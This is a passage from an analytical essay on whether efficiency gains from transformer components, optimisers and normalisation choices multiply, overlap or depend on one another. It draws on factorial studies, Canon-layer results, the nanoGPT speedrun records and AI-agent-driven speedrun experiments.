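Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with an analogy. A modern car with a Ford Model T engine may run far worse than the original Model T did, because the engine doesn't fit the rest of the car. Measuring the modern engine's value this way would exaggerate it. Likewise, an old component may do more damage in a modern transformer than it did among other old components. Each separately measured gain then includes the effect of a mismatch, and multiplying the gains counts several mismatches that the Retro Transformer doesn't have.

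On this account, the modern components depend on one another, but the same numbers could arise if the models with a single old component were less well tuned than the others. The researchers tuned the models with a single old component using the simpler of the two learning-rate searches described earlier, and the Retro Transformer using the full sweep. Such uneven tuning would inflate the separate gains without changing the combined gain, even if the components didn't interact.

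Small errors in the five gains would be enough to raise a true product of 2.7 to 3.55. Each gain would have to be about 6 percent too high, which corresponds to an error of about 0.02 in the loss, based on the slope of the fitted frontier at the target loss of 5.3. In the optimiser study by Wen and colleagues, a better warm-up and batch size alone lowered a model's loss by 0.035. If the true product is 1.33, each gain would have to be about 22 percent too high, equivalent to an error of 0.06 in the loss, which is harder to explain by tuning alone.

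Of the five gains, the one from changing the place of normalisation is the most likely to have been inflated by poor tuning. It is the largest, and models that normalise after each block are known to be sensitive to the warm-up and learning rate. If better tuning cut this gain from 1.87 to 1.42, the product would fall to 2.7 and match the individual curves. But even if this gain were removed, the other four would multiply to 1.9, more than the 1.33 from the fitted curves. So poor tuning of one model could explain the smaller shortfall but not the larger one.

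Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that "golden" settings might narrow the gaps they measured, and one of their tests shows how much settings can matter. SGD, an older and simpler optimiser, performed very poorly with batches of more than 128 sequences. With batches of 64, high momentum and no weight decay, SGD needed only 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW. If they had searched less thoroughly, they would have measured a much larger gain from AdamW. This doesn't affect the 3.55 figure, because the optimiser isn't one of the changes in the Retro Transformer.

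An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by adding each modern component alone to the Retro Transformer and tuning every model equally well. If the components depend on one another, the separate gains should be small and their product should be less than the combined gain. If the problem is tuning, the product should be about equal to the combined gain. One run at this scale takes about 900 times less compute than one of the 110-million-parameter runs in the factorial test whose compute was estimated earlier, so the experiment could include several seeds and a proper search over warm-up lengths and batch sizes.

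### Why the two shortfalls point in opposite directions

We can also estimate what such an add-one test would find. If only pairs of changes interact, the add-one product times the remove-one product equals the square of the combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues didn't make this calculation, but it follows from their figures:

$$\frac{1.33^2}{3.55}\approx 0.5\qquad\qquad\frac{2.7^2}{3.55}\approx 2.1$$

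The fitted curves give an add-one product of about 0.5, which means that the separate effects of adding the modern components one at a time to the Retro Transformer would multiply to a doubling of the compute it needs. That is hard to believe, because most of these changes caught on because they helped when researchers added them to existing models, and rotary encoding clearly helped the plain nanoGPT. So either three or more changes interact at once, or 1.33 is too low, or the separate gains are too high. The individual curves give a much more plausible add-one product of about 2.1.

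The same calculation for the nanoGPT study gives the products that a remove-one test should find. This puts both studies on the same footing:

| | nanoGPT, compact | nanoGPT, full | Modern vs Retro, fitted curves | Modern vs Retro, individual curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined gain | 3.48 | 1.80 | 1.33 | 2.7 |
| Add-one product | 3.65 | 1.92 | 0.5 (derived) | 2.1 (derived) |
| Remove-one product | 3.3 (derived) | 1.7 (derived) | 3.55 | 3.55 |
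| Interaction ratio | 0.95 | 0.94 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

Both papers report a combined gain below the product, but the interaction ratio, which always uses the add-one product, differs between them. It is slightly below 1 for the nanoGPT results, which suggests that the changes overlap slightly. For the Retro results it is well above 1, which suggests that they depend on each other.

The studies tested different things, so their results don't contradict each other, and replicating one wouldn't tell us much about the other. Rotary encoding is the only change they share. Sanderson and colleagues compared a model with layer normalisation to one without it, while Gundlach and colleagues compared different formulas and positions for normalisation, which all their models have. The models also differ in size by a factor of at least 14, and the texts differ in length by a factor of at least four.

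Gundlach and colleagues conclude that multiplying individual improvements overestimates progress. That is right for gains measured by removing components from a modern model, but most published gains come from adding a method to an older one. If the components depend on one another, multiplying published gains would underestimate the combined saving, and a forecaster who divided the product by 2.7 (3.55/1.33) because of this study would be correcting in the wrong direction. Published gains may well need a discount for a separate reason, which is that researchers tend to overstate their own results.

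### Other joint tests

Sengupta is the most careful recent test. Of its five changes, the largest improvements came from mixture-of-experts layers, the Muon optimiser and a hybrid that replaces some of the attention with Gated DeltaNet, a type of recurrent memory. The gains mostly combined, and the small interactions between them reappeared when Sengupta repeated the runs with a second random seed. This makes them more credible than interactions from single runs, including those in both studies above.

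However, all the models had the same training budget, so the test compares how far the loss fell, not how much compute each change saved. The mixture-of-experts models also had more parameters in total. The result supports multiplying as a reasonable approximation for small models, but it doesn't give an interaction ratio in compute. That ratio can be calculated from the study by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, and is 0.99 for their extra normalising step and greater depth.

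Grigorev tested four changes to a small model, first one at a time and then together. QK-Norm normalises the queries and keys before attention compares them. Per-head gating scales the output of each attention head, the value residual carries values from the first layer into later ones, and LayerNorm scaling shrinks the normalised vectors in deeper layers.

| Change to the baseline | Training loss | Reduction |
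|---|---|---|
| None | 3.247 | – |
| QK-Norm | 3.227 | 0.020 |
| Per-head gating | 3.245 | 0.002 |
| Value residual | 3.234 | 0.013 |
| LayerNorm scaling | 3.235 | 0.012 |
| All four | 3.194 | 0.053 |

The separate reductions add up to 0.047, slightly less than the 0.053 from all four together. Grigorev takes this as a sign of synergy and suggests that gating may help mainly when QK-Norm is present. To convert the reductions into compute gains, we can use the exponent of 0.093 and the floor of 1.9 from Gundlach's team. The separate gains are then about 1.17, 1.02, 1.11 and 1.10, which multiply to 1.46. The combined gain is 1.54, so the interaction ratio is about 1.06.

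The evidence for synergy is a difference of 0.006 in the loss. That difference depends on six runs and counts the baseline three times, so if these runs vary as much as Sengupta's, by about 0.0036, its error is about 0.013. The data therefore fit a ratio of 1 just as well. Training one more model, with only gating and QK-Norm, would test the proposed explanation directly. Ideally, this test would use several seeds, because gating's effect on its own is smaller than the noise.

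*Physics of Language Models* (2026) provides clearer evidence of overlap. It adds the same component, called a Canon layer, to several architectures. A Canon layer mixes each token's vector with those of the tokens just before it. Ordinary transformers have no built-in step for such local mixing, while some of the recurrent designs do. At 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the transformer and GLA5, a simple recurrent design, benefited most. GDN2, a more elaborate recurrent design, gained about half as much as GLA5 at every size. Mamba2 gained little, with a clear improvement only at 3 billion parameters.

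These are improvements in performance, so they can't go directly into the formula for the interaction ratio. The architectures also differ in more than their local mixing. But the pattern held throughout training and had already appeared in models with up to 100 million parameters, so noise is an unlikely explanation. Multiplying the gain from adding a Canon layer to a transformer by the gain from switching to Mamba2 would count much of the same improvement twice.

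## Why components help or hinder one another

Two changes overlap when they do the same job, because each leaves less for the other to improve. One change depends on another when it needs conditions that the other creates. To find out which is happening, a researcher needs four models: one with neither change, one with each change alone, and one with both.

Few studies publish results for all four combinations (neither change, A alone, B alone and both), and those that do mostly report benchmark accuracy or loss, not compute. The usual check is therefore whether the improvements add up. If a model scores 50 with neither change, 52 with A and 53 with B, it should score 55 with both, and a lower score suggests overlap. If accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the improvements add up if and only if the compute gains multiply. Where accuracy is levelling off, even independent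 changes together improve it by less than the sum of their separate improvements.

### Local mixing and word order

Canon layers, which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it, are the clearest case of overlap. An ordinary transformer has to use attention to combine neighbouring tokens, and attention is poorly suited to this. For example, if a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, the model should predict B next. Attention can't look ahead, so nothing computed at the first A can depend on B. One attention layer therefore has to copy A's identity to B's position, and a second has to match the later A with that copy and retrieve B.

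A Canon layer does the copying directly. Allen-Zhu tested this in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), which introduced Canon layers. To copy 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer with rotary encoding needed vectors of at least 128 numbers. With a Canon layer or a second attention layer, 16 numbers were enough.

**Canon layers and rotary encoding.** Rotary encoding helps attention find nearby tokens, so it should help less once a Canon layer is present. Part 4.1 tested this on synthetic tasks, such as following a chain of up to 16 links. Transformers with neither component scored close to zero. With Canon layers, removing rotary encoding made little difference overall. It slightly improved chain-following but lowered scores on a task with long nested grammars, where distances between far-apart tokens matter more. The best results came from combining Canon layers with rotary encoding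 on only a quarter of the dimensions.

Allen-Zhu found a similar pattern on real text, with models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Transformers with rotary encoding, Canon layers or both performed about equally well, and the model with neither was clearly worse. However, changing the random seed moved most benchmark scores by 1 to 3 points, so this test could easily miss a small extra benefit from using both.

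Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter transformer with Canon layers reached the plain model's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 28 percent fewer tokens. The plain model therefore needed about 1.4 times as many tokens. It already had rotary encoding, so this gain can be multiplied by the gain from adding rotary encoding, if both are measured at the same target. The figure doesn't measure what Canon layers would save in a model without rotary encoding, where they should save more. The Canon model also used rotary encoding on only a quarter of its dimensions, so the 1.4 is the combined gain from two changes.

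**Canon layers and the delta rule.** The most complete four-way comparison uses two recurrent designs, GLA5 and GDN2. Both store information about earlier tokens in a matrix of fixed size. GLA5 lets the old contents fade and adds the new token's information. GDN2 uses a delta rule, which reads what the matrix returns for the current key and then writes only the correction. Allen-Zhu gave both designs the same number of parameters, memory size and training text. The table shows their average scores on 13 benchmarks, with each benchmark's score taken from the best of two or three learning rates.

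| Parameters | Neither | Canon layers only | Delta rule only | Both | Difference from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 56.9 | 59.7 | 58.0 | 59.4 | −1.4 |
| 3 billion | 63.0 | 64.2 | 63.7 | 64.2 | −0.7 |
| 8 billion | 67.6 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.2 | −0.2 |

The delta rule adds 0.4 to 1.1 points without Canon layers, but with them its effect ranges from −0.3 to 0.2 points. The shortfall at 8 billion parameters is too small to mean much alone, but the training losses are consistent with it. GDN2 had a lower loss than GLA5 at every size without Canon layers, and the two curves nearly coincided once the layers were added.

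If the delta rule's compute gain is about 1 when Canon layers are present, the interaction ratio is about 1 divided by the delta rule's gain without them.

We can roughly estimate this for the 1.3-billion-parameter models from their loss per word (the logarithm of perplexity) on a set of Wikipedia articles. Canon layers lowered the loss by 0.048, the delta rule by 0.020 and both together by 0.041. To convert these into compute gains, we can use a plain transformer of the same size, whose loss fell by 0.027 when Allen-Zhu doubled the training tokens. At that rate, the gains are about 3.4 for Canon layers, 1.7 for the delta rule and 2.8 for both, and the interaction ratio is about 0.5. This is only a guide, because the conversion rate comes from a different architecture and the two plain transformer runs also differed in batch size and learning rate.

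The gains from the delta rule and Canon layers may overlap only partly. At 8 billion parameters, the delta rule added 1.8 points on MMLU without Canon layers and 1.0 with them, although MMLU scores varied by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints. Both the overlap and the gains seem to shrink as models grow. GLA5 with Canon layers needed 62 percent fewer tokens to match its own baseline on MMLU at 1.3 billion parameters, 40 percent fewer at 3 billion and 24 percent fewer at 8 billion. An interaction ratio measured on small models may therefore overstate the overlap in large ones.

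Mamba2, another recurrent design, comes with a short convolution that does much the same thing as a Canon layer. In Part 4.1, removing it reduced Mamba2 to about the level of the simpler GLA, so most of Mamba2's advantage over GLA came from mixing a few neighbouring tokens rather than from its more elaborate memory. Removing the same convolution from Gated DeltaNet, the design on which GDN2 is based, hardly affected its results on real text, as we'd expect if the delta rule already does some local mixing.

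On the synthetic tasks, though, the result depended on the skill. Gated DeltaNet retrieved information from its context about as well without the convolution, but it failed at manipulating stored knowledge and at nested grammar. So two components can overlap for one skill but not another, and a single average loss wouldn't show this.

### Normalisation and the learning rate

Pre-norm models need less warm-up and can also train at higher learning rates. If a high rate works only with pre-norm, the two changes depend on each other. In the extreme case, a post-norm model at the high rate never reaches the target loss, so raising the rate alone gains nothing and the interaction ratio has no finite value. A version of this problem occurred in the *Cramming* experiments, where the aggressive schedule needed pre-norm.

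The gain of 1.87 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for pre-norm probably includes some of this effect. They searched for a good learning rate for each model, so any benefit from a higher rate counts towards pre-norm's gain. But they kept the warm-up at 10 percent of training throughout, and a post-norm model might have done better with a longer one. Their tests don't show how much of the 1.87 would remain if both models used the same rate.

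The recent failure of HybridNorm illustrates the dependence better. HybridNorm uses pre-norm for the attention block and post-norm for the feed-forward block. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, it was one of only two changes that clearly improved a 1.2-billion-parameter model. At 3 billion parameters, training broke down with all three random seeds between steps 2,800 and 3,500, soon after the learning rate peaked at about step 2,000.

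Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the known instability of post-norm in deep networks, as the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24. But the larger model was also wider, and they trained both sizes at the same peak learning rate, although larger models often need a lower one. The effect of norm placement may therefore depend on the learning rate, but the result doesn't prove this because they didn't try a lower rate or a longer warm-up. Normalising a block's output isn't a problem in itself, since another variant, Sandwich Norm, normalises both the input and the output of each block but leaves the residual path alone, and it trained without trouble at 3 billion parameters.

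QK-Norm, which normalises the queries and keys, also stabilises training. The attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. Once RMSNorm has scaled both vectors to length √d, the score can't exceed √d, which is 8 for vectors with 64 entries. Learned scale factors can later change this limit. Since pre-norm also prevents instability, we might expect the benefits of the two methods to overlap.

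The evidence that pre-norm and QK-Norm overlap in preventing instability is mixed. Allen-Zhu trained pre-norm transformers with 8 billion parameters without QK-Norm and had no stability problems, so at least at those settings, pre-norm left little instability for QK-Norm to remove. But Zhao and colleagues found that adding QK-Norm to a stable pre-norm model raised average benchmark accuracy by 0.5 points at 1.2 billion parameters and 1.4 points at 3 billion, so QK-Norm must do something besides prevent breakdowns. Neither study tested QK-Norm on a post-norm model, a comparison that would reveal an overlap.

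Gundlach and colleagues trained three of the four models needed to test whether the gains from changing the normalization formula and its placement multiply. Their pre-norm model with LayerNorm needed 1.09 times as much compute as their pre-norm model with RMSNorm, and their post-norm model with RMSNorm needed 1.87 times as much. If the gains multiply, the missing model, post-norm with LayerNorm, should need 2.04 times as much. Training it would take very little compute at this scale and would show directly whether two of the changes in their combined test interact.

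*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), by Narang and colleagues, does include four results for the normalisation formula and ReZero. ReZero multiplies each block's output by a learned number that starts at zero, so every layer initially passes its input through unchanged. The final losses were:

| | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Without ReZero | 1.838 | 1.821 |
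| With ReZero | 1.858 | 1.875 |

RMSNorm lowered the loss by 0.017 without ReZero and raised it by 0.017 with ReZero, so the loss with both was 0.034 higher than the sum of their separate effects would predict. The optimiser, rather than a conflict between the two components, could have caused this reversal, because Narang and colleagues trained the ReZero models with Adam and the others with Adafactor. The final losses also come from single runs. Earlier in training, where Narang and colleagues averaged five runs of each model, the gap between the actual and predicted loss was only 0.013.

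### The optimiser and the architecture

Plain SGD multiplies every parameter's gradient by the same learning rate. Adam also divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been, so parameters with small gradients still move. This helps most when different parts of a network need very different step sizes. Gundlach and colleagues cite research suggesting that this is true of transformers, because the curvature of the loss varies a lot between their parts. If so, part of Adam's gain depends on using a transformer, and we shouldn't multiply that part by the gain from switching to transformers.

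Gundlach and colleagues argue that Adam's value depends on the architecture, citing the fact that most of the best LSTMs used RMSProp or plain SGD. This evidence is weaker than it seems because RMSProp, like Adam, adjusts the step for each parameter. Its popularity suggests that LSTMs could do without Adam's momentum, but not without adaptive steps. The LSTM in the paper's own experiments used AdamW without momentum, which is nearly the same as RMSProp.

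The old preference for SGD may also come from the small text datasets on which researchers often trained LSTMs. Overfitting was a serious problem on these datasets, and some researchers switched from Adam to SGD because it generalised better. Overfitting hardly matters when training on large amounts of web text. Gundlach and colleagues saw this with dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. Their LSTM had a higher loss with the recommended dropout settings (6.5) than without dropout (5.9). Advice about optimisers from the same period may be just as out of date for this kind of training.

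A direct test of whether Adam helps transformers more than LSTMs would need an LSTM trained with SGD on the same web text. Gundlach and colleagues trained the other three combinations: a transformer with AdamW, a transformer with SGD and an LSTM with AdamW. If Adam does help transformers more, switching to SGD should increase the compute an LSTM needs by less than the factor of 1.67 found for the transformer.

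The 1.67 depends on the batch size, since SGD did much worse with large batches. This is probably because larger batches mean fewer steps for the same number of tokens, and SGD becomes unstable if it takes larger steps to compensate. Gundlach and colleagues took their SGD settings from a 2025 study by Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, which found only a very small gap between Adam and SGD with the right settings. Adam's gain could therefore be close to 1 with small batches and enormous with large ones, so any fixed factor for Adam assumes a particular batch size.

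The optimiser mattered in the 2021 comparison too. ReZero and Fixup, which both change how a network starts training, did much worse than the baseline with Adafactor, so Narang and colleagues switched those models to Adam. They don't report the baseline's results with Adam, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was specific to the two changes.

The evidence on Muon, a newer optimiser, suggests less dependence. Muon adjusts the update to each matrix as a whole so that all directions in the matrix move by similar amounts. In Sengupta's half-factorial test, Muon's benefit mostly combined with those of the architecture changes, including mixture-of-experts layers. That test used small models and compared losses, but it's better evidence than the argument from old LSTMs because Sengupta trained the optimisers and architectures in combination.

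### Gates, activations and attention scores

Zhao and colleagues tested QK-Norm with two other changes, selective attention and GeGLU. Selective attention uses some of the attention heads to compute a mask that lowers the weight of distracting tokens. GeGLU is a gated activation like SwiGLU, with GeLU in place of Swish. The table gives average percent accuracy on twelve benchmarks.

| Change tested with QK-Norm | Neither | QK-Norm only | Other change only | Both | Difference from the sum |
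|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective attention, 1.2 billion parameters | 48.29 | 48.82 | 48.74 | 48.52 | −0.75 |
| Selective attention, 3 billion parameters | 49.89 | 51.29 | 50.97 | 51.08 | −1.29 |
| GeGLU, 1.2 billion parameters | 48.29 | 48.82 | 48.34 | 48.63 | −0.24 |

QK-Norm and selective attention appear to overlap. At both sizes, the model with the two components scored lower than the model with QK-Norm alone. Baseline runs with different seeds varied by about 0.21 points, so the difference between the combined gain and the sum of the separate gains has an error of about 0.4 points. The combined gain fell short of the sum by about twice that error at 1.2 billion parameters and about three times at 3 billion.

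The 3-billion-parameter comparison relies on a single baseline run. If that run happened to score half a point too low, both changes would look better than they are, and the true shortfall would be 0.8 points instead of 1.3. The paper also describes the mask as acting before the softmax when used alone but after the softmax when combined with QK-Norm. If the code matches this description, the fourth model isn't an exact combination of the two changes tested separately.

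QK-Norm and GeGLU show no clear interaction, which is unsurprising because they act on different blocks. But this is a weak test of independence because the baseline already used SwiGLU. GeGLU only replaced one gate with another, and it had almost no effect alone (0.05 points). Starting from an ungated baseline would be more informative.

**Gated attention.** Grigorev suggested that gating the output of each attention head helps mainly when QK-Norm is present. Zhao and colleagues found that the gate and QK-Norm together scored 48.55, slightly below QK-Norm alone at 48.82. The difference is within the noise, and it doesn't support the idea that QK-Norm makes the gate useful. They didn't test the gate alone, so we can't say whether the two interact.

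**Squared ReLU and gating.** Squaring the output of ReLU slightly improved ordinary feed-forward layers but made gated ones worse (Part 4.1), though the effects were small and the tests used synthetic tasks. A plausible explanation is that squaring acts as a gate, so a layer that already has one doesn't need another multiplication. The square of ReLU(z) equals z × ReLU(z), which is a gate whose two inputs come from the same matrix. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, an ungated layer with squared ReLU did at least as well as SwiGLU for the same number of parameters, which also suggests that squaring and gating are substitutes.

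Gating and Canon layers seem to help each other. According to earlier work cited in Part 4.1, gated layers store about 30 percent less knowledge than ungated ones when a model sees each fact only 100 times, because they train more slowly. Adding Canon layers made up about half of the difference. We can't turn this into an interaction ratio, because the test measures how many facts a model of a given size can store, not the compute needed to reach a given loss.

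### Why changes fail to transfer

If components interact, a change that helps in one codebase may do nothing in another, because the other components are different. In 2021, Narang and colleagues tested over 40 published modifications on a 223-million-parameter transformer and found that most made no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were small changes such as SwiGLU and RMSNorm, changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes that came from the codebase the team used.

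They considered whether mistakes or poor tuning could explain this. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied said it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, a disappointing variant that applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two did better than the original settings, and the best still had a loss of 2.265, compared with 2.182 for the standard model. This makes poor tuning less likely as a general explanation, though the test covered only one variant.

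Narang and colleagues concluded that improvements may depend strongly on details of the implementation. That is one form of mutual dependence, but failed replications don't prove it, because they would also occur if the original papers had overstated their gains by using weak baselines or reporting lucky runs.

Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their newer comparison, which tested a different set of changes, and they give examples of how transfer fails. One is HyperConnections, which replaces the residual connection with several parallel paths. They left out part of the original design because the shared code couldn't support it. Their partial version lowered accuracy by 2 points at 1.2 billion parameters and broke down at 3 billion, which is only weak evidence about the full method.

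GeGLU's benefit depended on the baseline. In 2021 it lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.792, because the standard model used ReLU. Five years later it made no measurable difference, because the standard model already used SwiGLU, which does the same job. As standard models absorb more improvements, we should expect more new ones to make no measurable difference, even if their original papers were accurate.

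Seven changes that had scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters did so again at 3 billion. However, all seven comparisons used the same baseline run, so an unlucky baseline run could have made all seven changes look good. Their ranking also changed, with the best at 1.2 billion falling to sixth at 3 billion.

### Which pairs overlap

The historical calculations don't include the pairs with the best evidence. Gundlach and colleagues didn't train all four models for any pair of the five changes they combined. The dependence between pre-norm and the learning rate may have contributed to their shortfall, because it affects the largest of the five gains. The overlaps with Canon layers can't have contributed, because none of the models had those layers.

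| Pair | Likely relation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers and the delta rule | overlap | strong: four models at each of three sizes, with matching loss curves |
| Canon layers and rotary encoding | overlap | moderate: clear on synthetic tasks, noisy on real text |
| QK-Norm and selective attention | overlap | moderate: four models at two sizes, but few seeds |
| Squared ReLU and gated activations | overlap | weak: small effects, mostly on synthetic tasks |
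| RMSNorm and ReZero | conflict | very weak: the optimiser differed as well |
| Pre-norm and a high learning rate | mutual dependence | moderate: a clear mechanism and failed runs, but no four-way test |
| Adam and large batches | mutual dependence | moderate: SGD failed with large batches, but no four-way test |
| Adam and the transformer | mutual dependence | weak: no LSTM trained with SGD on the same text |
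| Canon layers and gated activations | mutual dependence | weak: one synthetic test of knowledge storage |
| Muon and mixture-of-experts layers | near independence | moderate: a half-factorial test on small models |
| QK-Norm and GeGLU | near independence | weak: GeGLU had almost no effect to begin with |
| Pre-norm and QK-Norm | unknown | no test of QK-Norm on a post-norm model |
| QK-Norm and gated attention | unknown | no test of the gate alone with the same benchmarks |

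## Long series of changes and larger models

Most of the tests described so far combine two to five changes in small models. Developers combine dozens of changes in much larger models, and a few public projects have done the same on a scale that outsiders can follow.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100 processors. The model began as a 124-million-parameter copy of GPT-2, and it trains on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each record is a version of the training program that beats the previous best time. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the best time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

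The record has fallen much further since then. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists the records since January 2025 and adds a new one of 6.7 seconds:

| Date | Record | Speedup since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| January 2025 | 214 seconds | 13 |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31 |
| October 2026, before Brunborg | 39.9 seconds | 68 |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 403 |

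Brunborg used the machine's idle CPUs to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence (an n-gram) in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This works because text repeats itself. Some passages from well-known books and explainers occur one to five times in those 37 billion tokens, and on these the loss is 3.4 to 4.6 without hints and 0.03 to 0.19 with them. Most of the benefit, however, comes from more ordinary phrases. The hints cut the time sixfold, but the transformer itself did not become six times as efficient, because a lookup table now does much of the predicting.

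Each record starts from the code of the one before, and *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), which turned 19 of these steps into tasks for AI agents, gives each agent the previous record's script. Each speedup is therefore measured against the previous record. The first 77 records, which improved the time by an average of 4.6 percent each, would multiply to 31 even if many of the later changes had made earlier ones redundant, so neither the 31-fold speedup nor the 403-fold one is evidence that the changes are independent.

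To test for independence, someone would have to add a change from late in the series to the original 45-minute model. A good candidate is NorMuon, a refinement of the Muon optimiser, which entered the series with the third record. Adding NorMuon cut the time by only 0.6 percent, from 141.5 to 140.7 seconds. In the original model, which didn't have Muon, it would presumably have saved about as much as Muon did, because it does the same job. So its gain was small mostly because it was added after Muon.

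The same goes for METR's division of the credit. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas imported directly from papers and libraries, 3.0 to adaptations of existing ideas and 1.6 to ideas invented in the speedrun. These multiply to 32, which matches the total apart from rounding. But the first 20 records mostly updated an old design, with additions such as rotary encoding and QK-Norm, and included only one invention, Muon. A third of the later records were inventions, and contributors measured those on a model that was already much better. The factor of 1.6 measures what the inventions added to the other changes, and it might have been larger if the changes had been made in a different order.

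### Changes that later came out, and changes that failed

Some records removed or reversed earlier choices. Brunborg's list includes these:

- One record dropped the first feed-forward layer and cut the time by 0.5 percent. A later one dropped the first attention layer, along with other edits, and cut it by 0.8 percent.
- One record went back to using a single matrix both to read tokens in and to score the output tokens, which saved 2.5 percent. Two records later, a contributor split the matrix again for the last third of training, as part of a larger change that saved 2.4 percent.
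- Partitioned hyperconnections, a scheme with several parallel residual paths, saved 0.7 percent. Four records later, a contributor replaced them with a single saved activation and gained another 0.8 percent.

The hyperconnections still contribute a factor of about 1.007 to the product of all the records, although the model no longer has them. The arithmetic is correct, since the time did fall at that point, but it means the record gains don't measure how much each part of the current model contributes. Measuring that would require tests that remove one part at a time from the current model.

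Many of these gains are also small compared with the effect of changing how the organisers time a run. Brunborg's list includes one record that took 176 seconds at first, 179.8 with a new timing method and 180.8 with a newer version of PyTorch. That is a 2.7 percent difference, while most records since then have improved the time by less than 2 percent.

The record list also leaves out changes that didn't work, as METR points out. If contributors tried ten changes for each one that succeeded, the successful ones are those that happened to suit the model at the time. A series like this therefore makes changes look more compatible than a random selection of published ideas would be.

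Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) is more useful here because it describes failures too. The company let two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, work for two weeks on a version of the contest that fixes the model and data and counts training steps. Contestants may change only the optimiser, schedules, initial parameters and related settings. In about 10,000 runs, Claude Code reduced the count to 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. (In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a later comparison of 18 models, the best agent reached 2,726.) In one phase, the company required the agents to propose new ideas instead of recombining known ones, and neither improved on the baseline.

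The agents kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. Prime Intellect then had them remove components one at a time. Pruning and some retuning saved about 20 steps, or 0.7 percent, in Claude Code's best version, because some components were doing harm. Those components may have helped when the agent added them, until later additions reversed their effect. Or they may never have helped, since an agent that tries thousands of settings will keep some that only did well by chance.

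Two details from the same experiment fit either explanation. Claude Code's final version left out two Muon variants, Soft-Muon and NorMuon-lite, while Codex's kept both and reached 2,950 steps. The variants may help only alongside Codex's other choices, or they may have little effect either way. The second detail is that SOAP, another optimiser, was among the methods the agents gave up on early. Prime Intellect suspects they did so too soon, because they often tested a new optimiser without first retuning the learning rate. In the last round, the best versions from both agents used SOAP for part of the network. An addition can therefore fail because of bad tuning rather than a conflict with the other components.

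A proper test on the speedrun would take relatively little compute. One run of the March 2026 record takes 1.43 minutes on eight processors, or about 0.19 H100-hours, so removing 77 changes one at a time would take around 15 H100-hours for each random seed. Adding each change alone to the 45-minute model would take up to 460 H100-hours. By comparison, Prime Intellect's agents used about 14,000 hours on similar processors. The test would be difficult in practice because many records bundle several changes, and some later changes only make sense on top of earlier ones. The closest thing to such a test seems to be *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*, a project that rearranges the speedrun's components to get stronger plain baselines.

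### Time and operations in the speedrun

The speedrun measures wall-clock time, so a faster kernel counts as much as a better architecture. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses AI models to estimate the FLOPs behind each record. On those estimates, the 31-fold speedup over the whole series combines a factor of about 28 from doing less arithmetic with a factor of only about 1.1 from other gains.

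That seems hard to reconcile with the records. Eight of those on Brunborg's list changed only the PyTorch version, the kernels or the communication between processors, and their speedups already multiply to 1.12. Many other records are similar. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the seconds saved by each of 16 changes. The estimates total 28 seconds, with engineering changes accounting for 9.

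Both can be right, because the 1.1 is the net change in operations per second, found by dividing the fall in time by the fall in FLOPs. Better kernels raise that rate, but other changes probably lowered it. A small gate or a table lookup takes time but does very little arithmetic, and smaller batches tend to use the hardware less efficiently. Engineering alone may have raised the rate by much more than a factor of 1.1, with slower architectures offsetting most of the gain. The estimate shows that FLOPs are a good proxy for time in this series, which is what Gundlach wanted to know, but it doesn't show that engineering raised the rate by only 10 percent.

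The low figure also depends on the starting point, because the 2024 baseline already had FlashAttention and fused kernels. To estimate earlier gains, Gundlach compares the cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019, about $43,000 to $50,000, with the $672 that Andrej Karpathy, who wrote nanoGPT, spent on reproducing it in 2024. Hardware had become about 10 times cheaper per operation, and Karpathy used about a third of the FLOPs, which leaves a factor of roughly 2.25 for better use of the hardware. Gundlach says the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, so the true figure might be anywhere from negligible to fairly large.

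### Twenty small changes in nanochat

Karpathy also maintains nanochat, a small open-source project for training a chat model, with a leaderboard for the time needed to match GPT-2. In March 2026, he reported results from autoresearch, a set-up in which an AI agent edits the training code, tests each change and keeps those that help. The agent found about 20 changes that improved a 12-layer model. Karpathy called the changes additive and said they carried over to a 24-layer model, where together they cut the training time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

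The word "additive" doesn't show whether such gains add or multiply. The combined gain is 2.02/1.80 = 1.122. If all 20 changes are equally good, each gives a gain of 1.0058, or 0.58%. Multiplying the 20 gains gives 1.122, while adding the percentages gives 1.116, which would mean a training time of 1.81 hours instead of 1.80. The difference is 38 seconds, and Karpathy's times are rounded to the nearest 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds.

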